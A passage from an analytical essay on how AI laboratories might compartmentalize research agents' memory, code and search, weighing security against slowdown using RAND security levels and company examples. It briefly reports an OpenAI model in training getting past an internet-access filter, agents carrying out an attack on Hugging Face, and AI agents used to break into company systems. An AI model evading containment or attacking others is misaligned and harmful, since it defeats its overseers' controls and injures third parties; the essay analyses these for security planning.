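| Laboratory refuses | +0.48 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the laboratory does slightly better by refusing to close the channel. The rival faces the same choice, so both refuse and gain nothing, although each would have gained 0.40 if both had closed it. This prisoner's dilemma disappears if the slowdown is 3%, because each laboratory then gains by closing the channel even if its rival does not. An agreement would therefore matter most for measures that cause a moderate slowdown. The example leaves out a third company that never joins the agreement and would gain ground on both laboratories.

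The rival may have discovered the same method. If the method has a 50% chance of leaking from the rival, the laboratory's own precautions do half as much good, and the acceptable slowdown drops from 3.3% to about 1.7%.

Companies do reason this way about restraint that would put them at a disadvantage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, because the rest of the industry would have to join, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. Neither passage is about memory or compartments, but a company that holds both views will scrutinize any security measure that makes its research agents less useful.

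### Where RAND's levels begin to hurt

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match each of their five levels to an opponent with a certain staff and budget. The table lists the measures that would most affect research agents. The levels are cumulative, so a laboratory at the fourth level also applies the measures from the first three.

| Level | Opponent | Measures that affect agents | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
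| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Private internal copies of models for testing | Minimal |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing; control over which insights enter training data | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords; special access only when needed; monitoring of transfers | Noticeable |
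| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state behind them | Separate encryption for each compartment; few shared resources; no coding assistants hosted elsewhere | Reshapes work |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Nobody works across the top compartments; all work on insights happens at approved sites | Reshapes work, with no exceptions for convenience |

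The RAND study gives no percentages for the burden, so the levels can't go directly into the break-even formula. The first two levels would pass the break-even test at almost any plausible value of $L$. At the third, a laboratory would need to measure its own slowdown, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say security-conscious defence contractors already work under similar rules. At the fourth and fifth, a company with a short lead would probably need outside pressure or public money to adopt them.

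A laboratory doesn't have to adopt a whole security level at once, and some strict measures are easier for AI companies than for others. A bank that bans outside coding assistants may lose a good tool, but Anthropic or OpenAI can run its own model on its own machines. Other strict measures, such as shielded buildings and staff vetting, take years to prepare, so a company has to start before it knows how large its lead will be when they are ready.

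The people who judged these burdens were mostly security specialists. The twenty experts at the RAND workshop in May 2025 included four in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research. Their expertise makes the study a better source on how secrets get out than on how much a compartment slows a research team. The workshop also took place before agents did as much of the research as they do now, so experience with human teams must have shaped many of the answers.

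The experts largely agreed about the first two levels. They disagreed about productivity at the stricter levels, where both sides accepted that $d$ in the formula was large but disputed the value of $pL$. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most participants from the intelligence world thought these were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

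### What companies have done so far

OpenAI has partly closed one of the widest channels, shared access to code. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which draws on five people familiar with the company's practices, reports that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

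The size and complexity of the shared repository once offered some protection, because a person would struggle to find anything in it. An agent can search it much faster. According to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and, through them, reach the repository. So the chance of a leak through shared code has probably risen since OpenAI chose to keep the code together.

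An internal search tool is dangerous for the same reason. In October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Those documents were not about algorithms, and a charge does not establish guilt. If the account is right, though, a memory reset would not have helped here, just as it would not have helped against CamoLeak.

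TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral, a security start-up, spent a few days trying to break into Anthropic by hand and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts and Slack messages but no source code or model weights. Cathedral claimed that the messages included employees' discussions of sensitive model details, while Anthropic described the breach as limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems. If Cathedral is right, a company can keep its code safe and still lose the ideas in it through employees' conversations.

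The most detailed public account of compartments in AI work is METR's explanation, from February 2026, of how it keeps developers' secrets apart. METR evaluates unreleased models for several developers and doesn't compete with the laboratories. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can read what the model writes. METR also makes a secret copy of its agents and analysis code for each evaluation, even though the agents are public and all its core staff can read the code.

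METR's list of easy mistakes would be useful to a laboratory. For example, a calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room can reveal a project. Denying access to one model can reveal something about the others, just as a list of failed ideas can reveal what a laboratory is still trying. METR shows that people can work under these rules, but its evaluations are separate jobs with a clear end. A training team that changes the same code for two years would find it much harder to keep a secret copy in sync with everyone else's.

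Companies have been quicker to restrict outsiders. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but told its employees not to share information on certain subjects, including model architectures. OpenAI fired three safety researchers after an investigation into a leak about its model designs. It said they had broken rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said colleagues were now afraid to speak to outside groups or raise safety concerns. If he is right, the firings may also have closed a channel that safety work depends on.

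Another of the three, Jasmine Wang, said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to an executive's email, and that it never did. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem. Laboratories can more easily prevent agents from keeping permissions they no longer need, because they can make each agent's permissions expire when its task ends. OpenAI also uses AI models to look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between its systems, Help Net Security reports. This should make it easier to narrow what people and agents can read. It also gives one model access to the permissions of many teams, which could reveal a good deal about who is working together.

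The clearest evidence that a company will accept a serious delay comes from a containment failure. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after a person began to review it. OpenAI then paused both its internal use of models and its reinforcement training, in which a model learns from scored attempts. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, with two independent blocks on the route the model had used.

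The eleven-day pause lasted 3% of a year. If all research had stopped, the pause would have delayed progress by 0.36 months, and a laboratory with a four-month lead would offset that delay, on average, by cutting its yearly chance of losing the lead by nine percentage points. The actual delay was presumably shorter, because people could still plan, read and write code. But OpenAI was acting to regain control of its agents, under heavy public scrutiny, and could end the pause when the repairs were done. Compartments would slow research every year, and a laboratory would have no incident to cite when justifying them to impatient staff.

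OpenAI has kept adding security since then. The Indian Express reports that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, now leads an effort to secure its internal systems, and one source said that he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. When reporters asked about employees' complaints, OpenAI announced another internal security "sprint". But Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. The reported reassignment is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept slower research agents.

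### Which channels would come first

One might expect laboratories to start with codenames, limits on training data and a separate store for each project, and to restrict shared code and company-wide search last. The table compares this expectation with the evidence.

| Channel to close | Loss from closing it | Nearest RAND measure | Signs of acceptance | Would competitors close it? (author's inference) |
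|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing project and job names | Almost none | Codewords, level 3 | METR uses animal codenames | Likely |
| Agents' notes shared between projects | Small when work stays in one project | Compartment access lists, level 2 | METR separates sensitive projects | Likely |
| Shared code for the most sensitive projects | Moderate for teams that build on it | Access enforced by compartment, level 3 | OpenAI uses separate repositories | Likely |
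| Training models on internal secrets | Later agents know less about in-house methods | Control of training data, level 2 | No clear sign | Possible |
| Experiment trackers open to every team | Teams repeat each other's failures | Access enforced by compartment, level 3 | METR restricts who reads model transcripts | Possible |
| Caches shared between teams | Extra computing time | Few shared resources, level 4 | No clear sign | Possible |
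| One coordinating agent for many projects | Lessons don't pass between projects | No staff across top compartments, level 5 | No clear sign | Possible |
| Company-wide chat and document search | People and agents miss connections | Monitoring between compartments, level 3 | OpenAI has restricted sensitive work | Unlikely, except for sensitive projects |
| The rest of the shared code | Slows most engineering | Separate encryption for each compartment, level 4 | OpenAI has kept most code together | Unlikely |
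| All agents' notes, by deletion after each task | Large on long projects | Expiring copies of data, level 4 | No clear sign | Unlikely, except for routine tasks |

The expectation is best supported for codenames and separate stores. A codename takes a minute to choose, so even a tiny drop in the chance of a leak justifies it, although the size and timing of a job can still reveal the work. Separate stores let agents keep the notes they are most likely to need. Agents gained more from their own team's earlier papers than from other teams' papers in the one experiment that compared them.

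Laboratories may restrict training data later than expected. The RAND study includes these limits at the second level, where the burden is supposed to be minimal, and for most companies it probably would be. But an AI laboratory that wants to automate its research has an unusual reason to train on its own code and its agents' transcripts, because they are examples of the work it wants the next model to do. Leaving out the most secret projects would remove some of the best examples. The next model would be slightly worse at research, but this would appear only months later and would be hard to trace to the missing files. Training a separate model for each secret project would be expensive for a small team, so a laboratory would more plausibly start by filtering out a few named projects.

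Shared code doesn't fit the expected order, because OpenAI has already moved much of its most sensitive work out of the main repository. It closed off a small core and left the rest open, apparently deciding by subject. The same approach would work for chat and search. A search tool can check what each user is allowed to read, as OpenAI's data agent already does, which protects a secret project without taking the tool away from everyone else. Competition will probably keep laboratories from closing the widest channels any further than this.

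Closing channels by subject works only if somebody notices that a project is sensitive before its documents have spread. It also does little about mosaic inference, because the storage bill and the machine schedule would both stay in the open part.

Of the measures in the table, laboratories are least likely to delete every agent's notes after each task, even though they could order it in an afternoon. Deletion would slow long projects most, and it would do little for secrecy while the tracker and the code stayed open. The incidents of 2026 gave laboratories another reason to keep what agents write. OpenAI's researchers relied on the agents' written reasoning to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, as Hindustan Times reports. METR brought in an outside expert to help read the logs. If OpenAI had deleted everything the agents wrote, neither organization could have worked out why the agents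 carried out the attack.

A laboratory could move each finished agent's records into an archive that only investigators can open. Other agents could no longer read the notes, so the laboratory would lose the research benefit of memory, and a thief who got into the archive would still find all of them. This is a poor choice if secrecy is the only aim, but it would suit a laboratory that mainly wants to stop planted instructions from spreading while keeping evidence for later investigations.

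### What could change the answer

A proven theft could raise a laboratory's estimate of $p$. Suppose it believed that closing a channel would cut the yearly chance of losing a four-month lead by five percentage points, then raised that figure to twenty after a break-in. The slowdown it would accept would rise from about 1.7% to 6.7%. Its response would also depend on how the theft happened. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for China. That case is a reason to watch what employees copy, but it isn't evidence about the risk from an agent's memory. A laboratory would be more likely to start resetting agents if an intruder stole one agent's notes and a competitor then used what was in them.

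Regulation could do more than a theft, because it would bind the rival too. In the earlier example with a 4% slowdown, a rule that made both laboratories close the channel would leave each of them 0.40 months better off. Governments could also pay for measures that no company would buy alone. Amodei has called for more government help against spies, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think their two strictest levels might be unachievable without it. But a government worried about dangerous agents could require companies to keep full records for inspectors, and the companies would then have to protect those records instead of deleting them.

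Customers would probably push for a different kind of separation. A hospital or bank that uses an AI company's agents cares mainly about its own data, so it will ask for a store that no other customer's agent can read. The same software could later separate research teams, which would lower the cost of per-project stores. METR is more like a supplier that must protect technical secrets. Developers let it test models before release, and a leak could end the access its work depends on.

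Investors and insurers have a more direct interest in the company's secrets. Anthropic's filing warns that outsiders could take jobs there under false identities to reach proprietary data, and that others could pressure employees to share it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a company that divides its stores, but it would first have to value a secret it isn't allowed to see, and then decide whether a rival's sudden progress came from theft or independent discovery. Insurers might find it easier to demand ordinary controls, such as access lists and prompt removal of old permissions, which the lower RAND levels already include.

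A joint commitment would remove the advantage of refusing, but only if each company could trust the others to comply. No laboratory will let a competitor inspect its memory stores, but an outside group could check who has access to each store, whether the training data leave out the agreed folders, and whether expired permissions have been removed, mostly without reading the research. METR's new access to Anthropic is the closest existing arrangement, and Anthropic has already told its employees to exclude model architectures from that access.
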